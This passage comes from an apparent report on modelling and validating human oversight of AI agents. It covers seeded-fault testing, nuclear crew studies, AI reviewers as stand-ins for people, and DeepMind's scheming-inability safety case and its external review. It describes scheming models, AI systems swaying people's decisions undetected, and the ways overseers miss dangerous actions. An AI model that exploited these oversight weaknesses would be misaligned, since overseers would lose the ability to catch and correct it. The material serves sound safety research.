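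The gap can also change which of Chiodo and colleagues' arrangements a system belongs to. They discuss a case before the EU's Court of Justice about a lender that relied heavily on an agency's credit score. A person at the lender appeared to make the final decision, which would be an endpoint action. But that person looked only at the score, so Chiodo and colleagues regard the arrangement as trivial monitoring in practice.

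Departures from procedure are not always errors. An engineer may check a second tool for backups although no rule requires it, and she may have caught several mistakes this way without her employer knowing about the habit. If the employer then sets a target of one minute per request, she may drop the habit and still follow every written rule. A modeller who had read only the procedure would predict no change in her detection rate. To learn about such habits, the modeller has to watch people work or ask them how they decide, preferably when they don't fear punishment for an honest answer.

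### A reserve for events nobody has listed

Even after a careful search, a modeller can set aside some probability for events that are missing from the list. Suppose that share is r, and that oversight fails whenever such an event occurs. Then

total chance of failure = (1 − r) × chance of failure in listed events + r

In the example with the 30-minute limit, the engineer responds too late, or nobody responds, 17.9% of the time. Adding a 2% reserve for unplanned conditions raises the total to 19.6%. This assumes that oversight always fails in those conditions, which is pessimistic because people sometimes improvise well. A modeller with evidence of this can use a lower failure rate.

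One objection is that the reserve is arbitrary. Nobody can measure the frequency of events that nobody has thought of, so a manager who wants to approve the system can choose 0.1% and an opponent can choose 10%. The number may also look like the result of analysis when it is a guess.

One reply, as with human error probabilities, is that leaving the number out amounts to guessing zero, which past incidents give good reason to doubt. Records can also narrow the range of plausible values. Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate for unseen species and words. It estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new kind as roughly the share of past observations whose kind has occurred only once. If a company has recorded 50 oversight failures, and 4 were of kinds that occurred only once, the next failure has about an 8% chance of being a new kind. If those 50 failures came from 10,000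 requests, the chance that the next request leads to a new kind of failure is about 0.04%.

That estimate depends on how finely someone sorts the failures into kinds, omits undiscovered failures, and is reliable only if the future resembles the past. A new version of the agent could immediately make it obsolete, so the company would do better to treat it as a starting point and raise it after a major change.

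The company may not need a precise figure. If it can accept a total failure rate of up to 20%, it can calculate that r must stay below about 2.5%. People can then debate whether unlisted events are more common than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact value.

The reserve for unknown events matters most when the listed risks look very small. If a model estimates the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 requests, adding a reserve of 0.04% raises it to about 41 in 100,000, and refining the estimates for listed events would barely change the total. The reserve doesn't identify which unknown event to prepare for, but it strengthens the case for precautions that work whatever the cause. For example, a tested backup that the agent cannot reach lets the company restore its invoices after a wrong approval, a late refusal or a deletion through a route nobody knew existed.

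## How the models are validated

The reserve for unlisted events is a guess, and so are many of the other numbers in these models, such as how quickly a reviewer tires. Validating a model means gathering evidence that its results are true of the people and systems it describes. This involves four questions, and a good answer to one doesn't make up for a bad answer to another.

Published models sometimes contain mathematical mistakes, such as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' original definition of stability and Wang and Rachev's figure for their reviewers' capacity. One safeguard is to reach the same result in two ways. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derived formulas for how long a worker should check an AI's draft, then simulated two million drafts for each setting and got matching results. Lijo notes that such checks verify the algebra and estimators but not whether the model matches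 the world.

Turan's model assumes a reviewer who starts out catching every dangerous action, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. Changing how fast the model's reviewer tires can't remove that gap.

Modellers have to test a model on results they did not use to set its parameters, because a formula with enough parameters will fit almost any past records. Douer and Meyer's model predicted the pattern of people's reliance on a machine well, but not how much weak judges would contribute.

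One test of a model is whether it holds in the setting where people will use it. A model that works for students judging rectangles may fail for an engineer who has forty requests waiting and a meeting in ten minutes.

### Predictions tested on reactor crews

The most thorough test of predictions comes from nuclear power. For the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, 13 teams of analysts used human reliability methods to predict how often control room crews would fail at certain tasks. Researchers compared the predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway. Earlier benchmarks had compared the methods with each other, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. This is a weaker test because the methods could agree and still be wrong.

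The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance didn't know the predictions. The group assessing the predictions finished its review before it saw any crew's results.

The crews faced two emergencies, each in an easy and a complicated version. In the first emergency, a tube bursts in a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. In the second, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew can't restore it, they have to cool the reactor directly by releasing hot water and pumping in cold.

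| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator in time | 1 of 14 |
| The same, with the radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 |
| Notice a leaking valve within five minutes of closing it | 7 of 7 |
| Start direct cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 |
| The same, with two of the three water-level readings wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Start direct cooling before core damage, after failing to start it earlier | 0 of 7 |

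"Failed" here means that a crew missed a deadline or target set by the researchers. Every crew did eventually isolate the damaged generator.

Even without the highest and lowest for each task, the predictions differed by a factor of up to 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the lost water supply. No method was consistently the most cautious, so a regulator can't choose one and treat its results as a safe upper limit.

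Many teams of analysts underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. NRC attributes this partly to the teams that gave too little attention to the thinking crews do while following a procedure. Some crews watched the water-level trends but were so absorbed in restoring the supply that they didn't notice the readings were wrong. Of the three crews that started direct cooling in time, only one had worked out that the readings were faulty. The other two had unintentionally let the reactor's pressure rise, which met a different condition for starting direct cooling, so counting only successes would overstate how many crews made a correct diagnosis.

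The last row of the table concerns dependence between checks. Most teams used THERP's formulas, which raise the chance of a second failure after a first, and many predicted too many failures as a result. The crews had 25 more minutes, and the faulty readings became easier to recognise in that time. The NRC concludes that analysts should consider how the available information changes, and rely less on fixed features such as whether the same crew does both tasks. The result doesn't show that THERP is too pessimistic about two engineers who read the same screen a minute apart, because the second engineer has no new information.

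Fourteen crews are too few to test a prediction that failure is rare. When none of 14 crews fails, the 90% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.01% to 13%. Predictions of 0.1% and 10% would both be consistent with that result. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether analysts had ranked the tasks correctly and identified what made them hard.

In the simulator, the crews also worked in threes instead of the larger teams at their own plant, and they used screens instead of the panels they knew. People may feel less stress when they know that no reactor is at risk.

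### Analysts who use the same method

At Halden, nearly every team used a different method, so nobody could tell whether the methods or the analysts caused the disagreements. A follow-up in the United States therefore gave most methods to at least two teams. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams predicted the performance of four crews in a plant's training simulator. The teams could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

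The crews went through three scenarios, which provided data on four tasks. All four crews failed the hardest task, and three failed the second hardest. No crew failed the other two, though one could not attempt the easiest because of a simulator fault. Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, but many again underestimated how hard the hardest one was.

For most tasks, teams using the same method gave probabilities within a factor of about ten of each other. SPAR-H, the method behind the engineer's 28% chance of failing to stop a deletion after an alert, was less consistent than the others. If a second analyst put her chance of failure at 2.8%, the company in that example would expect to lose data once every 16 years instead of every six, which could easily change whether it pays for another safeguard.

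Liao and colleagues trace the disagreements mainly to choices the methods leave to the analyst, such as how to divide up a task and whether to assume people will notice and correct their own errors. In methods based on response time, a small difference in the time allowed can greatly change the result. One team produced a very low probability because it misunderstood which failure to assess. Studying a task in more detail did not always lead to better estimates.

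Teams sometimes gave similar numbers for different reasons, which the NRC considers a sign that the methods are less reliable than they look. For example, two analysts might both give the engineer a 28% chance of failure, one because of the crowded chat channel and the other because of the short deadline. They would then tell her employer to fix different things.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports overall findings that largely matched those from Halden. This is useful support, but both studies tested trained operators who knew something had gone wrong, whereas an engineer approving routine requests has had no such warning.

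### Seeded errors

An employer can use seeded errors to measure an overseer's detection rate during ordinary work. The established example is threat image projection at airports. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. It then displays a message that the threat was artificial, so that nobody searches the passenger for it.

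For a coding agent, the equivalent is a fake request to delete an important folder, which the software blocks even if the engineer approves it. The employer also needs cases it knows are sound, so that it can count false alarms.

Seeded faults may be easier to catch than real ones. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs for wrong figures. It caught 89% of those copied from another company's accounts, compared with 44% to 67% of other kinds. The copied figures were easier to spot because they appeared twice in the same brief. Seeded faults can also be harder to catch, because real ones often come with other clues. An agent that has misunderstood its task may explain itself oddly, but a fake request might come with a sensible explanation.

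To find out which is true, the employer has to compare results on seeded and real faults. Lijo planned to do this, but the AI that drafted the briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 attempts. Reusing real faults from past incidents helps, though reviewers may remember them.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Suppose 1% of real requests are faulty and the employer adds enough fake faulty ones to raise the faulty share to 10%. The best possible reviewer in the earlier signal detection table would catch 46% of faults during the test but only 10% some time after the seeding stopped, so an employer who wants the higher rate has to keep seeding.

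### How many trials are enough

If an overseer misses 1% of faults, and each trial is independent, the chance that she catches 300 in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Catching all 300 therefore supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the miss rate, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. To allow for one miss and still support a rate below 1%, the employer has to plan for about 473 trials.

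The same rule applies to an AI system's own errors. Lijo calculates that 140 drafts without a mistake support an error rate below about 2.1%, if the drafts are independent.

Trials run on one person on the same day are not independent, because her fatigue affects all of them. Suppose the engineer is exhausted one day in five, and catches no faults on those days and every fault on the others. Her true miss rate is 20%. If her employer runs all 300 trials on one day, there is an 80% chance that she is rested that day and the employer concludes that she misses less than 1% of faults. With ten trials a day on 30 randomly chosen days, the chance of this mistake falls to about one in 800. The result still applies only to this engineer, and a colleague may be much worse.

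Analysts often ignore this problem when they combine results from several people. Lijo simulated studies in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each. When the analysis treated all 240 tasks as independent, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time. An employer should therefore spread its trials over many people and shifts, and calculate the uncertainty from differences between people as well as between trials.

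### AI models as stand-ins for people

Testing hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers sometimes use AI models as stand-ins for human overseers. Two studies from 2026 show that this method can reveal a lot about AI reviewers, but that the results are hard to apply to people.

In Lijo's financial experiment, each brief contained nine figures from companies' quarterly accounts, and some briefs had one deliberate error. The reviewer was a Claude model that could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes lost, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

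Lijo's theory predicted that the reviewer would check a little more each time the stated error rate rose. On average it did, but in 96% of individual reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked every line. Comparing only averages would have hidden this mismatch between the theory and individual reviews.

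The experiment also tested a formula used in other models of review. Bartolucci and Vivo, for example, assume that a reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the last and that some chance of an error always remains. With one, three and nine lookups, the reviewer caught 32%, 48% and 100% of the seeded errors. The reviewer caught the most errors per lookup in the first few lookups, as the formula predicts, but missed none with nine. The formula may suit a long piece of software better than a brief that a reviewer can check completely.

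In another part of the experiment, Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error, when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 wrong figures. It missed none when it knew the true rate. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% claim as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the claim unverified and then checked nothing.

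This supports the prediction, from Huang and colleagues' model of human workers, that overestimating an AI system leads to less checking. But people seldom receive exact costs and error rates, and they get bored and tired. The AI reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up in this part of the experiment, whereas some of the Halden crews looked straight at faulty readings and didn't recognise them as faulty. The 540 sessions also used only a few Claude models, with a single model as the reviewer, so they provide little evidence of how much reviewers differ.

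In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI overseers trust an answer more when it comes with a longer account of how the AI reached it. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of the customer's requirements or broke one, and the models were always shown the review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the account from nothing to a long list of steps that included a false claim to have checked the broken requirement. They also varied whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name.

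The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the account. But when the reviews had no names, the share of good recommendations the models rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest. For one model, it rose from 58% to 96%. The models' ability to tell good recommendations from bad, measured by d′, hardly changed, but they needed less evidence to reject one. Adding the restaurants' names greatly reduced these false alarms, though three of the five models still rejected more good recommendations as the account grew longer. The other two, both from Anthropic, changed little.

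Longer accounts made some models more suspicious, which is almost the opposite of the automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues found in radiologists. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and Chen and colleagues didn't test any people. But an employer who used one of these models to predict how staff would behave might prepare for too many refusals when the real danger was too few. A different model would also give a different prediction. The study can't show whether a persuasive account would hide a subtle problem, because the evidence was always visible. All 4,551 judgements also concerned the same 19 tasks.

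Tests with AI stand-ins help researchers find unclear instructions or badly made seeded errors before people take part. Where a company uses AI reviewers, these tests measure the actual overseers. Before using a model as a substitute for people, a researcher should give both the same cases and check that they miss the same kinds of fault and respond in the same way when conditions change. This check matters because reading Carro and colleagues' debates tended to help people but made some AI judges worse.

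### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single source of data covers everything in a model of oversight.

| Source | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | Misses, false alarms and the effect of changing one condition | Simple tasks, low stakes and often inexperienced participants |
| Simulator | How trained people handle rare emergencies, including timing and teamwork | Few participants, who usually expect trouble |
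| Field logs | Workload, waiting times and refusals over months of real work | Nobody knows which approved outputs were faulty |
| Incident review | Delays between organisations and events missing from the model | Covers only failures that somebody noticed, so it can't give a failure rate |

A field log of refusals (often called overrides) doesn't show how many faults an overseer missed, although such logs are large and easy to collect. Suppose two engineers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous, and each refuses 30. One stops 18 dangerous requests and 12 harmless ones, while the other stops 2 dangerous requests and 28 harmless ones. The log shows 30 refusals for both. Investigating the refusals would show that the second engineer was right only twice, but not whether she missed other dangerous requests or received only two.

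Somebody has to examine approved requests to find the misses. The second engineer approved 970, including 18 dangerous ones. A random sample of 100 has about a 14% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. The employer can improve its chances of finding them by sampling more heavily from requests that look risky, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total. But if the person who checks the sample shares the engineer's belief about nightly backups, she will miss the same faults.

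### Sensitivity analysis

Even after testing, some inputs will remain uncertain. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes these inputs and sees how much the result changes. The earlier event tree, in which the agent attempts five dangerous deletions a year, can serve as an example. If m, h and b are the chances that the monitor, the engineer and the backup fail, the expected number of losses a year is

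5 × [m + (1 − m)h] × b

The earlier values (m = 10%, h = 28% and b = 10%) give 0.18. The table varies one input at a time over illustrative ranges.

| Input | Range | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor fails | 5% to 30% | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Engineer fails | 10% to 60% | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Backup fails | 1% to 30% | 0.02 to 0.53 |

The uncertainty about the backup matters most, so the company should test its backups before it pays for a better estimate of the engineer's error rate. That conclusion depends on the ranges, which also need some justification.

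Changing one input at a time can understate the total uncertainty. The company loses data about once in 140 years if all three inputs have their best values, and about once a year if all three have their worst.

The modeller should also change the form of the model. The formula above treats backup failure as independent of the deletion. If the agent can reach the backup and deletes it along with the folder half the time, b is at least 50%, which is outside the range in the table. In the off-switch game, replacing a constant 5% error rate with the Boltzmann rule reversed the robot's decision about the low-stakes action. A modeller choosing a range around 5% would not have included the Boltzmann error rate of 38% without having already thought of it.

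### A minimum set of tests

Before an organisation relies on a model of oversight, it should at least do the following:

1. Check the calculation by a second method and try extreme cases. An overseer who approves everything should prevent no harm, and adding an ideal overseer should never make the result worse.
2. Measure misses and false alarms with seeded faults and known sound cases, spread over many reviewers and shifts. Report each kind of fault separately, because a good average can hide a fault that everyone misses.
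3. Write down predictions for people and cases that played no part in building the model, and compare them with a simple rival, such as a constant error rate. If the simple rival predicts as well, the extra detail has not earned its place.
4. Change something that the model treats as important, such as the number of requests, and check that reviewers' behaviour changes as predicted.
5. Ask a second analyst to apply the model independently, and compare the reasons as well as the numbers.
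6. Run an unannounced drill, including at night, and time everything from the first sign of trouble until the agent actually stops.
7. Vary the uncertain inputs and the main assumptions together, and identify the values at which the organisation would make a different decision.
8. Audit a sample of approved outputs regularly, and repeat the relevant tests when the AI system, the interface or the reviewers' work changes.

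An organisation with few reviewers may not be able to run enough trials to support a very low miss rate. If so, it should use the highest miss rate consistent with its data. After 30 independent trials without a miss, that rate is about 10%.

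## What goes wrong when a model leaves human error out

Testing overseers is slow and expensive, so a company may prefer to assume that they will catch every problem that reaches them. We can see the effect of this assumption most easily by working out the same deployment with and without human error.

### One deployment, worked out twice

Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter sends 90 of the dangerous actions and 500 harmless ones to an engineer, and allows the rest. An engineer who makes no mistakes stops all 90, so 10 dangerous actions get through.

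Now suppose the engineer recognises 60% of the dangerous actions she sees, and 85% of her answers arrive in time. If the agent goes ahead whenever an answer is late, the number of dangerous actions she stops is

100 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 46

About 54 get through, more than five times as many as with an ideal overseer. These inputs are illustrative, and 60% may be too high. If she did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 90 would get through.

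The table shows what would happen if the company could make one of the three shares perfect.

| Improvement | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| The filter sends her every dangerous action | 49 |
| All her answers arrive in time | 46 |
| She recognises every dangerous action she sees | 24 |

The three shares are multiplied together, so raising any one by a tenth of its value would help equally. But detection matters most here because it has the most room to improve.

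A manager who assumes an ideal overseer would spend the money on the filter, because nothing else in the calculation can be improved. If the filter sent the engineer 95 dangerous actions instead of 90, the manager would expect the harm to halve, from 10 to 5. With the engineer's errors included, the harm falls only from 54 to about 52.

### Bad decisions that follow

A company that can tolerate 20 dangerous actions a month would approve this deployment if it assumed an ideal overseer, and would then far exceed its limit. Telling the engineer to concentrate couldn't solve the problem, because about 24 dangerous actions would get through even if she recognised every one she saw.

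The same assumption makes more review look safer. If the company sent her all 10,000 actions, an ideal overseer in her place would let no dangerous ones through. But even if the same share of her answers arrived in time, the change would help only if she still recognised more than 54% of the dangerous actions. She recognises 60% now, which leaves little room for decline, and she would have 17 times as much to read. Dangerous actions would also drop from 15% of her cases to 1%, and people who seldom see a fault tend to demand more evidence before they report one. Turan's reviewer, who tires, likewise missed more when the guard escalated everything.

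A modeller can also count one safeguard as two. The filter misses 10% of dangerous actions and sends the rest to the engineer to decide, and she misses 40% of those. Of every 100 dangerous actions, 10 never reach her and she misses 36 of the other 90, so 46 get through even if all her answers arrive in time. Multiplying the two miss rates gives only 4, which would be right if the filter and the engineer could each stop any action independently. Two teams can make the same mistake without any arithmetic. The filter's designers may accept a weak filter because a person checks the actions, while the engineer's manager may give her less time because there is a filter.

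When the company discovers that 54 dangerous actions got through instead of 10, it may blame the engineer for all 44 extra ones. She approved about 31 of them. The other 13 or so went through because time ran out before she answered, and she would have refused about 8 of those if she had answered in time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers, even though that person had little control over what happened. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

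Some blame may still be fair, since an engineer can stop doing her job. But in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against making scapegoats of operators.

### A safety case that relied on oversight

Leading AI developers make similar assumptions. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness, which includes knowing how people deploy and monitor it, and stealth on a par with the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It tested Gemini on both and concluded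 that the model was almost certainly incapable of such harm.

Whether an AI would need such exceptional stealth depends on how well people oversee it. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. If people oversee the AI less effectively, a less stealthy model could do severe harm, and Gemini's poor results on stealth would be much less reassuring.

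*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent review of the argument by six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They concluded that, in this step, "Oversight is assumed, not evidenced." DeepMind had labelled the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in its paper, only a short analogy with employees.

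They also object that the paper never specifies who reviews the model's work, who can approve actions, how quickly anyone can intervene or how they would shut the model down. Without these details, nobody can work out even a rough equivalent of the engineer's 60% and 85%.

The reviewers then argue that AI systems are harder to oversee than employees. AI systems work faster, can produce more than people can realistically review, and may have narrow skills that overseers can't follow. Many copies of one model can also fail in the same way at the same time. Developers have commercial reasons to relax oversight, and people check less as they come to trust a system. Overseers are also subject to automation bias, fatigue, time pressure and manipulation. The reviewers note that in one of DeepMind's own tests, AI models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If an AI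 helps write the software that monitors later AI systems, the monitoring is no longer an independent safeguard.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) supports the point about volume, reporting no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code from automated research. The queueing models of AI review are a partial exception, but they were built without data from real reviewers.

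Barrett and colleagues' historical counterexamples are less convincing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both cases show that a damaging change can pass ordinary checks without concealment. But they were accidents, so we can't infer from them how well ordinary checks stop people who intend harm. Knight Capital's loss is also below the $1 billion the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm.

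DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company. In its original paper, DeepMind had already acknowledged several of the objections: AI may act faster than people can follow, people may have too much AI-written code to review, and commercial pressure may weaken oversight. DeepMind nevertheless expected its argument to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues respond that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

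DeepMind's safety case may have been a research exercise. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment, and they judged it by the stricter standard for such decisions. They praised its clarity and described its gaps as typical of the field. The missing evidence on oversight still matters if the safety case was a research exercise, because the required level of stealth depends on that evidence.

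### Laws that presuppose working oversight

Lawmakers also rely on overseers whose performance nobody has measured. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Under Article 14, they should also remain aware of automation bias, so its drafters did not assume an ideal overseer. But an overseer who can override a system may still almost never notice when she should. Article 14 sets no minimum rate for detecting errors and prescribes no test to measure it.

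For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check may add little protection if both people compare the same blurred image with the same photograph.

These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a recruitment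 tool sold in November 2027 might never have to meet Article 14. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that their overseers are competent.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, relies on human involvement in two ways. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, so a bank that has an employee decide on each loan may fall outside the rule. The rule also has exceptions, such as when a customer gives explicit consent, but the customer can then ask for a person to intervene. If bank employees approve whatever the software recommends, the rule fails to cover decisions that are automated in practice, and asking for a person to intervene does not change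 the customer's outcome.

The EU's Court of Justice has limited the first problem. In the credit-scoring case that Chiodo and colleagues discuss, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The EDPS goes further and recommends that organisations presume a system is automated wherever operators rely heavily on its recommendations, but this guidance isn't a legal interpretation and doesn't settle what Article 22 requires.

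Much of the guidance lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, with an example for each. One is that operators have the authority and means to overrule the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had too many cases, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Another mistaken assumption is that operators share the law's goals. The guidance cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't. They also tended to put their company's interests first, a problem that getting better at detecting errors wouldn't solve.

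The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises organisations to give operators enough time, protect them when they overrule the system, show them real failures during training and audit how often they simply agree with the system. It also warns against using oversight to justify a defective system. The makers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to catch its errors. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

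Ben Green made a similar argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws: the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies require, and the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could review and approve both before an agency uses the algorithm.

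Green's first point is too strong as a general claim, because detection varies greatly with the task, the evidence and the workload. But the proposal only moves the burden of proof, so it can hold even if people don't always fail. An agency would have to show that its own staff can do the job. The hardest part may be showing this before deployment, when the agency has only laboratory studies and simulations.

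### Oversight that has to be documented

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, apply a similar burden of proof to companies. They criticise the AI Act for assuming that oversight is effective. They say lawmakers assert this without evidence and leave standards bodies to make it true. They also distinguish control from oversight, though others often call both oversight. Control prevents failures and takes place before or during a system's operation. Oversight, in their narrower sense, is a management function or takes place afterwards, and can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control. By these definitions, the engineer exercises control when she refuses a deletion, and a manager who audits her approvals a month later exercises oversight.

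For each method, they want developers to record:

- when it operates and which risks it addresses
- what the people involved actually do
- the conditions it needs in order to work
- how it can fail
- how and when somebody will review it

They argue that without public or externally reviewed documentation, a claim of oversight can't be distinguished from "safety-washing", meaning false reassurance about safety. For the coding agent, the company would have to document that the engineer must answer before the time limit and may approve requests without reading them, which would make it harder to assume an ideal overseer.

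Manheim and Homewood also suggest a simple measure, coverage × detection × remediation, for organisations that have nothing better. The calculation for the engineer has the same form, with remediation as the share of her answers that arrive in time.

Documenting oversight helps only if somebody checks the numbers, because a company can claim a 100% detection rate as easily as a modeller can assume one. Manheim and Homewood also accept that some systems have no adequate method of oversight, because the AI acts too fast or people don't understand it well enough to recognise a failure.

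### What idealised models are good for

Idealised models can still be useful because they give an upper bound on how well oversight can work. If the company can tolerate only 5 dangerous actions a month, it can reject the design without testing anyone, because even a perfect engineer would let 10 through. But the bound isn't enough to approve a design. It may also be wrong if the model omits something useful that people do. For example, the engineer might read the agent's log out of curiosity and stop one of the 10 actions that the filter never sent her.

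Idealised models can also isolate one mechanism. By assuming a perfectly rational person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed clearly that a robot's uncertainty about what the person wants gives it a reason to accept correction. If the person also made errors, the effect of uncertainty alone would be harder to see. Leaving error out works as long as it would only weaken the mechanism a little. It fails when error reverses the result, as when the robot in the off-switch game does better by ignoring a person who is right 85% of the time. It also fails when an opponent can exploit the errors, as a dishonest debater can by steering the argument towards a question that the judge gets wrong.

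A third defence is that a model can rank designs correctly even if its absolute numbers are wrong. Suppose one filter sends the engineer 90 dangerous actions and another sends 80. With an ideal overseer, 10 and 20 dangerous actions get through, respectively, while with the real engineer, 54 and 59 do. The first filter is better with either overseer, provided that the engineer's detection rate and speed are the same for both filters.

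The ranking can reverse if the better filter also sends her thousands more harmless actions. If she catches 60% of the dangerous actions the second filter sends her, she stops more with the first filter only if she catches more than about 53% of the ones it sends.

An idealised model also can't rank designs that differ only in how they handle human failure. Suppose the company changes its rule so that the agent waits when an answer is late, instead of going ahead. An ideal overseer is never late, so she lets 10 dangerous actions through under either rule. With the real engineer, the number falls from 54 to about 41, but the agent can't carry out about 75 of the 500 harmless actions until somebody answers. A company relying on the idealised model would see no reason to make this change, although the change prevents more harm than a filter that sends the engineer every dangerous action.

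A modeller can leave the detection rate as an unknown, d, rather than replace 100% with a guess of 60%, which might only add false precision. With the original rule for late answers, 100 − 76.5d dangerous actions get through each month. If the company can accept 30, d has to be at least 92%. The company can then plant known faults to measure how close its engineers come to that rate.
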